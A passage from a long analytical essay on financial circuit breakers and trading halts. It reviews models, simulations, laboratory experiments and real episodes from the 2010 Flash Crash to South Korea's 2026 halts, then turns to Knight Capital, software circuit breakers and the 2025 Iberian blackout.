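But some people lose money by trading on mistaken beliefs. In the draft's example, the pessimists, who misjudge the dividend, end the day with 9.57 percent of total wealth on average if trading never stops and 9.64 percent if halts are possible, so halts protect them slightly from their own mistakes. The published paper concludes that halts can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on whether investors trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. An exchange can't easily tell which is happening, because the employee and the mistaken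 speculator may send identical sell orders.

### Triggers based on volatility

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) proposes halting trade when volatility, instead of the price, crosses a threshold. In the paper's model, a falling price makes a halt more likely, and investors' anticipation of the halt then affects the price, producing a magnet effect. A volatility trigger weakens this effect in the model because no particular price causes a halt.

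Price and volatility triggers would also halt trading on different days. An index that fell 1.25 percentage points an hour from the opening would reach the American 7 percent threshold just after 15:00, but might never be volatile enough to trip a volatility trigger. An index that dropped 4 percent and recovered within five minutes could trip the volatility trigger without reaching the price threshold. Hurried selling also raises volatility, so traders might still try to sell before a halt. Lera and colleagues call their proposal a first step and say it mitigates the problem.

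Chen gives similar advice in Vereckey's article. He doubts that price alone should trigger a halt and would have regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. If they use a price threshold, he recommends setting it wider in markets that are normally more volatile. A 5 percent threshold is five times the typical move in a market with 1 percent daily volatility, but less than twice the typical move in one with 3 percent.

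In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) study runs in which investors sell because they expect others to sell first. They find that the best threshold for a circuit breaker depends on whether investors need cash now or only fear needing it later. A regulator who sets one threshold in advance can't know which kind of run will occur.

### Simulated traders

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) uses a simulation to compare halts with price limits, which keep the market open but prevent orders beyond a set price. A thousand artificial traders take turns to order one share. Each predicts the price from a fixed fair value of 10,000, the recent trend and random noise. For part of the simulation, 15 percent of orders are replaced with mistaken sell orders at the highest price any buyer is offering,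 and many traders react to the falling price by dumping shares.

Both rules compare the current price with the price a certain number of orders earlier. These are the average falls over 100 runs when the rules allowed a difference of 100:

| Orders looked back | Fall with a price limit | Fall with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 2,000 | 1,296 | 869 |
| 5,000 | 612 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 315 | 315 |

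When the rules were too loose to take effect, the price fell by about 2,050. The price limit did worse over short periods because unfilled sell orders collected at the lowest permitted price. Each order expired only after another 10,000 had been placed. By then the limit had moved down several times, and the sell orders left at each level blocked a recovery. Halts avoided this because nobody could place an order during one. American exchanges do accept orders during a halt, so a real halt might not have this advantage.

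Other assumptions also favour halts. The mistaken orders run out after a set time even if the market is closed, so every halt removes some of them. The fair value never changes, so every large fall is an error. The traders ignore the halt rule, so they cannot rush to sell before a halt, which is the magnet effect. The simulation can therefore help an exchange work out how to contain a faulty trading program, but it cannot test for the magnet effect. Mizuta and Yagi themselves limit their preference for halts to erroneous orders in individual stocks.

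*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a simulation that reproduces the magnet effect with nine market halts in six countries in March 2020. Before the real halts, prices accelerated and traders behaved more alike, as in the simulation. The model also predicts a jump in trading volume, but volume fell in most cases. Buyers may have withdrawn before the halts, in which case a few urgent sales would have been enough to move the price.

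### Students in laboratory markets

Laboratory markets use real people, usually students trading for small sums, instead of assumptions about behaviour. In experiments published in 2001 and 2005, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman had participants trade an asset with an uncertain final payment, and in some periods gave a few of them better information about it. Halts did not bring prices closer to the asset's true value. Participants traded earlier when an interruption seemed near, as Subrahmanyam predicted. But they received no outside news during halts, so the experiments couldn't test whether a pause helps investors who are waiting for news.

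*Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) reports an experiment in which 80 students, in groups of four, each received one share per round. In good rounds, a share paid 20 points to anyone who held it to the end. In bad rounds, everyone still holding a share had to sell. The first seller in a group received 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2, whether they sold by choice or not. Good and bad rounds were equally likely, and every four seconds the screen showed a new clue about which kind of round it was.

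In two of the four conditions, the market froze for ten seconds if two students tried to sell within three seconds of each other. Two more clues appeared during the freeze. Magnani and Munro also varied the accuracy of the clues, which were right 67.5 percent of the time in some sessions and 53 percent in others. The chance that both clues in a freeze were right was therefore about 46 percent in the first case and 28 percent in the second.

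With good clues, halts raised the students' earnings by 6.7 percentage points of the maximum possible in good rounds. With poor clues, halts lowered earnings by 5.6 points, and students made their first sale about three seconds sooner. In the second half of the sessions, the gain with good clues grew stronger, while the loss with poor clues shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, so the harm may have come partly from inexperience.

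The students sold early even when they didn't have to. With poor clues and no halts, the first sale came on average when the chance of a bad round was about 52 percent. A student who kept her share at that point could expect at least 10.6 points (a 48 percent chance of 20 and a 52 percent chance of no less than 2), but could sell it for 8 at most. Dislike of risk could explain such sales, and a pause with reliable news gives cautious people a reason to wait.

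These results support a cooling-off period only if useful information arrives before trading resumes. They provide little evidence on Greenwald and Stein's other hope, that a pause attracts buyers, because the experiment used a fixed list of prices instead of buyers. The ten-second freeze was also long for rounds that lasted 32 seconds on average.

### AI trading agents

Programs built on language models may respond to a possible halt differently from students or simple simulated traders. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the central banks' experiment that Breeden mentioned in her speech, will have such programs manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It will examine how the programs interpret information and respond to constraints. The project's poster adds two aims relevant to halts, which are to study how the programs amplify market stress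 and to explore interventions that change their behaviour. The project began in June 2026 and has no results yet, and its stated aims do not mention trading halts.

The magnet effect could lead similar agents to sell at the same time. Funds A, B and C sold one after another because a halt would have cost each of them a different amount. If all three got the same estimate of that cost from the same language model, they would wait until the chance of a halt passed 11 percent and then sell together. Researchers could test for this by adding a halt rule to the simulation, telling only some of the agents about it, and comparing when the two groups sell.

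## What happened when markets were halted

Real halts involve real money, unlike halts in simulations or in laboratory experiments with students. But researchers cannot observe how the same day would have gone without the halt, so they compare it with something else, such as the minutes before the halt or a different set of shares. Their conclusions depend heavily on which comparison they choose.

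### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling, partly because of the Greek debt crisis, when an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

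The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed in a joint report that September. By 14:45 the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contract trades, automatically paused it for five seconds. The exchange's rule applies when the next trades would set off a chain of waiting sell orders and push the price too far at once. After the pause the price steadied, then began to rise.

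The company's program kept selling until about 14:51, while the price was recovering, so the recovery did not depend on the program finishing its sales. Buyers had returned, as Greenwald and Stein's theory predicts. This is the best-known success of a short pause, but it is a single case. Some buyers may have been waiting for a price that low and would have bought even without the pause.

The pause also applied only to futures. Many individual shares kept falling after 14:45, and some traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60 percent away from those a few minutes earlier. A pause in one market can help that market recover while a closely linked one is still collapsing.

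### China's four days with a halt rule

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent.

Both levels tripped on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute pause, the index took about six minutes to fall from the first level to the second. On 7 January it took about two minutes, and the market traded for less than 15 minutes that day. The China Securities Regulatory Commission withdrew the rule that evening. It denied that the rule was the main cause of the falls but accepted that there had been some magnet effect.

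China's two thresholds were so close together that when trading resumed after the first halt, the market was only 2 percentage points from closing for the day. An American market is still 13 points away after its first halt. The second Chinese halt was also far worse for anyone caught in it, because it lasted until the next morning. Anyone who needed to sell that day had good reason to do so as soon as the market reopened.

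*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a European Securities and Markets Authority paper, gives this rush as a possible explanation for what happened. It is right to be cautious, because Chinese investors were also worried about weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, due on 8 January. Any of these worries could have led sell orders to build up during the pause.

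The index rose about 2 percent on 8 January, without the rule. The regulator had also announced new limits on sales by large shareholders the day before. Either change could have calmed investors, so the rise doesn't show what effect the rule had been having.

### Four American halts in March 2020

The current American thresholds had never tripped before March 2020, when the pandemic led to four halts in eight trading days. At the SEC's request, the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, studied them with advisers from six investment and trading firms. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives this timeline:

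| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Close against previous day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 09:34:13 | Recovered to 5.5 percent down, then fell | −7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 09:35:44 | Recovered somewhat, then fell | −9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 09:30:01 | Reopened lower, recovered, fell again late in the day | −12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Fell further, then rallied | −5.2 percent |

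On three of the four days, the index closed below the 7 percent level that had triggered the halt. These lower closes don't mean the halts failed, because news about the pandemic kept getting worse and a pause cannot make shares worth more. On 16 March, for instance, prices fell in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. The market never reached the second threshold of 13 percent, though it came close that day.

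The working group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed "volatility in the market, without causing harm". It recommended making the existing rules permanent, unchanged. But the study was partly the exchanges' assessment of their own rule. An earlier task force, whose work the group built on, had also avoided recommending any change that did not address a known deficiency. This is a sensible way to maintain a safety system, but it favours the existing rule when the evidence is unclear. It is also much easier to check that messages arrived and auctions ran than to find out whether prices would have been calmer without a halt.

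The one problem the task force found was in futures trading. E-mini futures could not fall more than 5 percent overnight, and they had hit that limit before each of the three morning halts. Sellers then had to wait, which may have added to the selling when the share market opened. CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent in October 2020. It also began reopening futures five minutes before shares after a halt, so that investors could see a futures price before the share auctions.

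The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry group, reached a similarly favourable conclusion in *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which used detailed records of trades and quotes around the four halts. After trading resumed, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The study found no magnet effect, since traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation's chief executive said the results showed that the American rules were adequately designed. The federation's members run such rules, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

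Comparing the minutes before and after a halt has a further weakness here. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually at its most volatile even on a quiet day, so some calming by 09:50 would have been normal even without a halt. On 16 March there was only one second of trading before the halt, and most S&P 500 shares had not finished their opening auctions. Only the 18 March halt came after a long period of regular trading.

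The federation's study also compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with companies just outside it, and found no significant difference in the effects. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether index membership mattered, but it can't show what the halts did, because trading in all of these shares stopped at the same moment.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses this problem with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. If the spread (the gap between the best prices to buy and sell) widens from 2 cents to 8 in the affected group and from 2 cents to 5 in the other, the method attributes the extra 3 cents to the halt. This is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the halt, which is hard to ensure when all American shares stop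 trading together.

The study found that halts raised volatility and widened spreads immediately after reopening. They also increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most, which fits the theory that a pause brings back buyers. The study concludes that halts helped to stabilise the market despite worsening trading conditions at first. People who had to sell in the first minute after reopening still faced worse conditions than those who could wait.

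These results may conflict less with the federation's than they seem to. Prices could jump around for two minutes after reopening and then settle, so that average volatility over the first half hour was lower than before the halt. A study of only the first two minutes would then find more volatility, while a study of the full half hour would find less. If the trouble is confined to the reopening, regulators may need to change the reopening auction more than the halt itself.

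### Short pauses in European shares

Halts in single shares are far more common than market-wide halts, so researchers can study thousands of them. Guillaumie and colleagues studied halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU trading venues. They found that volatility was significantly lower after a halt. Spreads were wider, but halts did not harm price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with new information.

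A sample this large greatly reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't remove the selection problem. A halt starts when a price has just moved unusually far, and unusual movements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a share typically moves 0.2 percent a minute and a halt starts after it moves 3 percent in one minute, the next minute's trading would probably have been calmer even without the halt. To isolate the effect of halts, a researcher would need to compare these movements with equally sharp ones that didn't trigger a halt.

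Guillaumie and colleagues also examined shares that trade on several venues. When the main venue halted a share, investors could still trade it on the others, but they mostly stopped and waited for the main venue to set a price in its auction. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. The finding partly answers the worry that a halt on one exchange sends the selling to another, at least for short pauses in the same share. The Flash Crash shows that this can fail to hold for different but related products.

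Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied the run-up to 3,271 short interruptions on two large European venues. As the price neared the threshold, trading became less aggressive, less active and less volatile, and falling prices began to turn back, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The result was the same whether or not the venue disclosed its thresholds. Disclosure should have made a difference if fear of a known threshold had been driving trades.

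### Why only some studies find a rush to sell

The clearest disagreement is over the magnet effect. Clapham and the World Federation of Exchanges found no such effect, while Chen and colleagues found that volatility in E-mini futures accelerated near the American thresholds. The Chinese regulator also believed it had seen the effect.

How long traders expect a halt to keep them from selling could explain much of this. A European trader who misses a sale usually waits a few minutes, so she has little reason to rush to sell before a halt. A Chinese trader in January 2016 could be kept from selling until the next day. The American rule falls between the two. Its first halt lasts 15 minutes, but a trader may also fear that the market will reach a later threshold.

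The studies also measured different things. Clapham and the federation looked at what happened before actual interruptions, while Chen and colleagues also used days without a halt. The federation's test was weak for the three morning halts because traders had so little time to rush. The findings of Dong and colleagues partly support both sides, since prices fell faster before the March 2020 halts but volume was mostly lower.

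The studies agree more about trading costs. Guillaumie and colleagues and the difference-in-differences study both found wider spreads after halts. The federation found that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-share ones, possibly because they have fewer ways to offset their risk when everything has fallen. None of these studies concluded that halts did lasting damage to prices, but they did not cover a market that halted repeatedly for months.

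### South Korea's market halt and its sidecar

Circuit breakers halted trading in South Korea in 2026. The Korea Exchange runs the main KOSPI market and the smaller KOSDAQ, which has many technology companies. If either index stays at least 8 percent below the previous close for one minute, all trading on that market stops for 20 minutes. *Unprecedented Market Panic… KOSPI and KOSDAQ Trigger 'Circuit Breakers'* (Park, 2026) explains that the exchange then collects orders for 10 minutes and reopens trading at a single price. So investors go half an hour without continuous trading, about twice as long as in the United States.

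The exchange also has a weaker measure, called a sidecar, which pauses only program trading, for five minutes. In program trading, computers send orders for many shares at once. Some of these programs profit from gaps between futures and share prices. If futures suddenly fall below the value of the underlying shares, the programs buy the futures and sell the shares, which passes the fall on to the share market. The sidecar is meant to interrupt this.

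A sidecar halts only program orders in the direction of the market's move. On the KOSPI, it starts when futures on the market's 200 leading companies move at least 5 percent from the previous close and stay there for a minute. On the KOSDAQ, futures must move 6 percent and the share index 3 percent in the same direction. Ordinary investors can keep selling shares, and futures keep trading, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*.

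A sharp rise can also trigger a sidecar. One stopped program trading at 09:06 on 10 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). The KOSPI had opened 4.55 percent up and was 4.78 percent up at 09:10, but one calm interval can't show whether the sidecar kept prices steady.

### Eleven market halts in one year

The KOSPI had six market-wide halts between 2000 and the end of 2025. It had seven more by 13 July 2026, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). Trading halted again on 28 and 29 July, the first time this had happened on two consecutive days, and then on 15 October and 6 November.

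The halt of 6 November began about three minutes after the opening. *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴* (윤, 2026) counts it as the 11th of 2026, while *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), a Yonhap report in The Korea Times, calls it the 10th. The 11th is more likely, because Park counts nine by 29 July and *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制* (陈 and 孙, 2026) counts the October halt as the 10th. That makes 17 halts since the rule began.

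The sidecar count rose even faster. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the KOSPI had 49 by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. The KOSDAQ had 32. By 25 November the KOSPI total had reached 62, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years combined, according to Edaily's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). Edaily's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026) reports another on 4 December, which brought the total to at least 63.

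Each halt followed bad news. Herald Business (2026) links the first four to the crisis between the United States and Iran, a jump in oil prices, fear of higher American interest rates and a fall in American technology shares. The November halt followed American elections that raised fears of tighter rules for AI data centres, which use Korean memory chips. But bad news is common, and it had caused only six halts in the previous 25 years. Korean commentators give several reasons why the market reacted so much more violently in 2026.

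### Leveraged funds

At the end of May, the exchange listed funds that multiply the daily gains and losses of a single stock, either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. Five of the first seven halts followed these listings. The two chipmakers make up a large part of the KOSPI, so anything that moves their shares also moves the index.

Such a fund has to sell after a fall. Suppose investors have put 100 billion won into a fund that promises twice a share's daily return. The fund needs 200 billion won of exposure to the share. If the share falls 10 percent, the exposure is worth 180 billion, and the fund has lost 20 billion of its investors' money. With 80 billion left, it needs only 160 billion of exposure, so it must sell 20 billion. In general:

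amount to sell = L(L − 1) × investors' money × percentage fall

where L is the multiple that the fund promises. After a rise, the same formula gives the amount it must buy. The funds can therefore make both falls and rises larger, which would fit a year with sidecars in both directions.

The timing of the halts only partly supports this explanation. Two halts came in March, before the funds existed. Funds also tend to make these adjustments near the close of trading, but the halts of 26 June, 29 July, 15 October and 6 November all began before 12:40. The November halt came too early for that day's fund adjustments to have contributed much. Investors may still have sold their holdings in the funds earlier in the day, as Park reports for 29 July, or sold shares because they expected the funds to sell later.

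The KOSPI then went almost eight weeks without a sidecar, from 20 August to 13 October, according to NewsTomato's *코스피, 4%대 급락…두 달 만에 매도 사이드카* (2026). Leveraged funds more likely enlarge shocks that start elsewhere than cause these swings on their own. If they were enough to cause the swings, the quiet period would need its own explanation, such as investors leaving the funds. Measuring how much the funds enlarge shocks would require data on their daily trades.

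### Margin calls

Many Korean investors also buy shares with money borrowed from their broker. Suppose an investor borrows 6 million won to help buy shares worth 10 million won. Her broker requires the shares to be worth at least 140 percent of the loan, or 8.4 million won. An 8 percent fall reduces their value to 9.2 million won, and a second 8 percent fall reduces it to 8.46 million. Another fall of 1 percent takes them below the limit. The broker then demands more money, known as a margin call, and sells her shares if she can't pay.

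Margin calls can prolong a market fall beyond the day of a halt. Financial News reports that the KOSPI rose on the day after nine of the first 12 halts. But it fell 4.9 percent on 7 July, when trading was halted, and another 5.4 percent the next day. Analysts blamed margin calls for part of the continued selling.

The old pattern of rebounds was weaker evidence for halts than it seems. If rises and falls were equally likely, the market would rise after at least nine of 12 halts about 7 percent of the time. Prices also often rebound after steep falls that don't trigger a halt. The change in July is even weaker evidence about margin calls, since it rests on a handful of days.

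The government acted on this explanation on 6 November, when it waived brokers' duty to maintain collateral ratios on these loans for three months, according to 송 (2026), in *증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다…“신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제”*. The waiver lets brokers hold off selling and addresses the reason for forced sales, whereas a halt only delays them for half an hour. But the loans remain, and if prices keep falling, brokers will lose more when they finally sell.

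### Overheating and concentration

Lee quotes the economist Shin Se-don, who considered the July falls an inevitable correction after prices had risen too far. Shin said nobody had complained when the market was rising abnormally. The index closed at about 8,930 on 25 June and had fallen 45 percent, to 4,923, shortly after the opening on 6 November. If shares were far too expensive in June, the market would have been working badly had prices not fallen.

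Overheating can explain why prices fell, but not why they fell 8 percent in a morning instead of 1 percent a day for several weeks. The concentration of money in a few companies helps explain the speed. On the afternoon of 29 July, SK hynix was down 18 percent and Samsung 13 percent, while food, tobacco and drinks shares were roughly flat. Under the SUSTech model, index-based halts should spread a crash to unrelated companies. That did not happen to the food, tobacco and drinks shares that day, but their owners still had to stop trading because the chipmakers' shares had fallen.

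Herald Business reports that individuals bought a net 5.4 trillion won of shares during the session of 26 June, while foreign investors sold 4.8 trillion. There were plenty of buyers, but only at much lower prices. If many of them were borrowing, each round of buying also created margin loans that could cause trouble in the next market fall.

### Whether the sidecar is too weak

Critics of the sidecar point out that it has often failed to stop a fall. On 26 June a sidecar took effect at 11:12, and the whole market halted 58 minutes later. Sidecars also came before the halts of 28 and 29 July, and Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026) describes the same sequence on 15 October. On 6 November the market halted first and a sidecar followed shortly after it reopened, so even a full halt had not ended the selling.

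These cases are misleading on their own. There were only 11 market halts, so at least 51 of the 62 sidecars recorded by 25 November did not lead to one. The exchange can't count all of those sidecars as successes, because some followed rises and many 5 percent falls would have stopped short of 8 percent anyway.

Critics also argue, according to Lee, that orders pile up during the sidecar's five-minute stop and then flood the market, and that traders may rush to place orders before it begins. Im adds that the rule cannot distinguish a dangerous disruption from a brief gap between futures and share prices. Its thresholds date from 2001. A 5 percent move was rare for most of the years since, but in 2026 it happened more than once a week on average. In *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, 서 (2026) warns that investors will start to ignore the sidecar because it is triggered so often.

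*"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (박, 2026) reports that the exchange has resisted calls to abolish the sidecar. The exchange argues that the sidecar is meant to stop shocks from passing between futures and shares, not to prop up the market. This defence is fair, so a later market-wide halt doesn't prove that the sidecar failed. Testing the exchange's claim would require measuring whether stopping program trading steadies the gap between futures and shares. The old 5 percent threshold still applied on 10 November.

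Lee reports that the United States dropped its own sidecar in 1999 after the SEC found that halts could interfere with price discovery. Hong Kong lets trading in a major share continue for five minutes within a price band. That keeps a price visible, but orders can collect at the edge of the band, as they did in Mizuta and Yagi's simulation of price limits. Raising the Korean threshold would be simpler and would reduce false alarms, but it would also let larger shocks reach the share market before the sidecar was triggered.

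### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers can estimate the effect of Korea's market halt by comparing days when the index just reached the 8 percent threshold with days when it nearly did. A day when the index fell as much as 7.9 percent should resemble a day when it fell 8.1 percent in most other respects. Because the fall must last one minute to trigger a halt, researchers can also compare falls that stayed past 8 percent for 50 seconds with falls that stayed there for 60.

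Unfortunately, the near misses aren't fully comparable to the halts. An index that recovers after 50 seconds has already found the buyers that a halt is supposed to bring, so it would probably have done better than a halted one even without the rule. The rule can also change behaviour on days when no halt occurs. If traders sell at 7 percent down because they fear a halt at 8, the rule has already affected the market, and a near miss doesn't show what would happen without it.

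Eleven halts in a year is also a very small sample, and the halts may not be independent of each other. The sale of an indebted investor's shares on 29 July, for example, may have resulted from the fall on 28 July. News reports don't settle the causes either. Xinhua's English report on 15 October listed American inflation as the first cause, while its Chinese report that day didn't mention inflation and blamed doubts about AI investment.

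On 29 July the KOSDAQ halted at 12:19 and the KOSPI 13 minutes later, before the KOSDAQ had reopened. On 15 October the gap was about 15 minutes. Investors who could no longer sell on the KOSDAQ may have sold KOSPI shares instead, or the same news may have affected the larger market a little more slowly. Exchange records could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the investors selling on the KOSPI in those minutes also had unfilled orders on the KOSDAQ.

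Sidecars are frequent enough for a direct experiment. The exchange could announce that, whenever futures met the 5 percent condition, a computer would decide at random whether to stop program trading. At the 2026 rate, a year would produce about 30 occasions with a stop and 30 without. Because the choice would be random, the two groups should differ little apart from the stop. Traders would know about the lottery, so the experiment could not measure how a guaranteed stop affects their behaviour beforehand. It could still show whether stopping program trading for five minutes makes trading calmer over the next half hour. A lottery for full market halts would be much harder to justify, because the exchange would deliberately leave a collapsing market open half of the time.

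## Case reports of stops outside the exchanges

A market-wide halt starts when an index falls, so it does not protect against a faulty program that pushes some shares up and others down. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, ran such a program by mistake on 1 August 2012. In about 45 minutes, the program built up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order, explains why nobody stopped the program sooner. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

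### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the feature on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

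In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

At 08:01 on 1 August an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven went out before the market opened at 09:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously. By the time Knight stopped the flow, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares.

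Senior staff saw the positions grow from the opening. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected it to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, at roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a circuit breaker set at $2 million would have tripped within a second, and one set at $100 million in about 40 seconds.

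Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They had some reason to hesitate, because the router carried at least 1 percent of American share trading and disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, but a written rule would have settled in advance when to do so.

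According to a footnote in the order, Knight already had automatic stops elsewhere, in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down once their losses passed a limit. The firm paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3 percent of what it lost on the faulty trades.

### The circuit breaker between online services

Programmers use a circuit breaker to stop one program from calling another that no longer responds. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the design in his 2007 book *Release It!*. The names of its three states come from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the switch is closed:

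- While the breaker is closed, requests pass through and the breaker counts failures.
- Once failures reach a threshold, the breaker opens and refuses every request immediately.
- After a waiting time, the breaker is half-open and lets a trial request through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

Suppose the housing agency's program looks up ten addresses a second in the city's building register, and counts a lookup as failed after one second without an answer. The breaker opens when 10 of the last 20 lookups have failed, then waits 30 seconds before each trial lookup. If the register stops responding, the breaker opens about two seconds later. If the register recovers 70 seconds after the breaker opens, the trials at about 30 and 60 seconds fail, and the one at about 90 seconds succeeds. By then the agency has waited 20 seconds longer than necessary,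 and about 900 claims are waiting.

A shorter waiting time would reduce that delay but would put more load on a register that is still recovering. Sending the backlog of 900 lookups all at once could also bring the register down again. The programmers must also decide what happens to claims during the outage. If the program treats a missing address as a sign of fraud, the breaker will protect the register but harm the tenants. Holding the claims in a queue is safer, as long as the agency keeps paying the rent.

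This kind of breaker responds to failed requests and can't detect wrong answers. In the Novak case, the register could have returned its false entry for 12 Canal Street promptly every time. Exchanges also accepted and executed Knight's orders, so a breaker that counted errors would have stayed closed and let orders through for the whole 45 minutes. Knight needed a check that compared the orders entering its router with those leaving it, and the SEC found that it had none.

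### How disconnections spread the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including the automatic disconnection of generators.

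A solar farm or power station disconnects when the grid's voltage is too high, because high voltage can damage its equipment. That makes sense for each plant, but in Spain it made matters worse for the others. The plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Each time a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further until more plants reached their own limits.

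ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings, gives the three main losses:

| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts | Five provinces, including Segovia and Seville |

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, three groups of generators in Spain disconnected before the grid collapsed. The second group disconnected 19 seconds after the first, and the third followed one second later. At 12:33:19 the Iberian grid began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24 it had lost its last link to France.

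Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, above the usual European limit of 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Operators also had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand, and only about 58 percent of its capacity was in use at 12:32.

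Both countries had an emergency scheme that automatically cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. According to Power Magazine, it worked exactly as designed. But it was designed for a shortage of power and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also leaves power lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

The same type of scheme had helped in July 2021, when Iberia lost its connection to the European grid for about an hour and Spain lost its imports from France. Some customers lost power, but the system suffered no major damage, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. ACER also warned that it was essential to keep generators on local networks connected. In 2025 many rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose, and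 grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

The plants still needed automatic protection, because high voltage can wreck transformers that take many months to replace, whereas Portugal restored its grid in about 12 hours and Spain in about 16. The panel recommends checking the voltage settings, making small solar systems stay connected through brief spikes, and having operators investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days. The plants' settings were only part of the problem, since in the panel's simulations larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

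Software circuit breakers can spread a failure in a similar way. Suppose three servers share 900 requests a second, and each can handle 400. If a breaker cuts off one server after a fault, the other two receive 450 requests each, which overloads them and opens their breakers too.

### California's action against Cruise and Waymo

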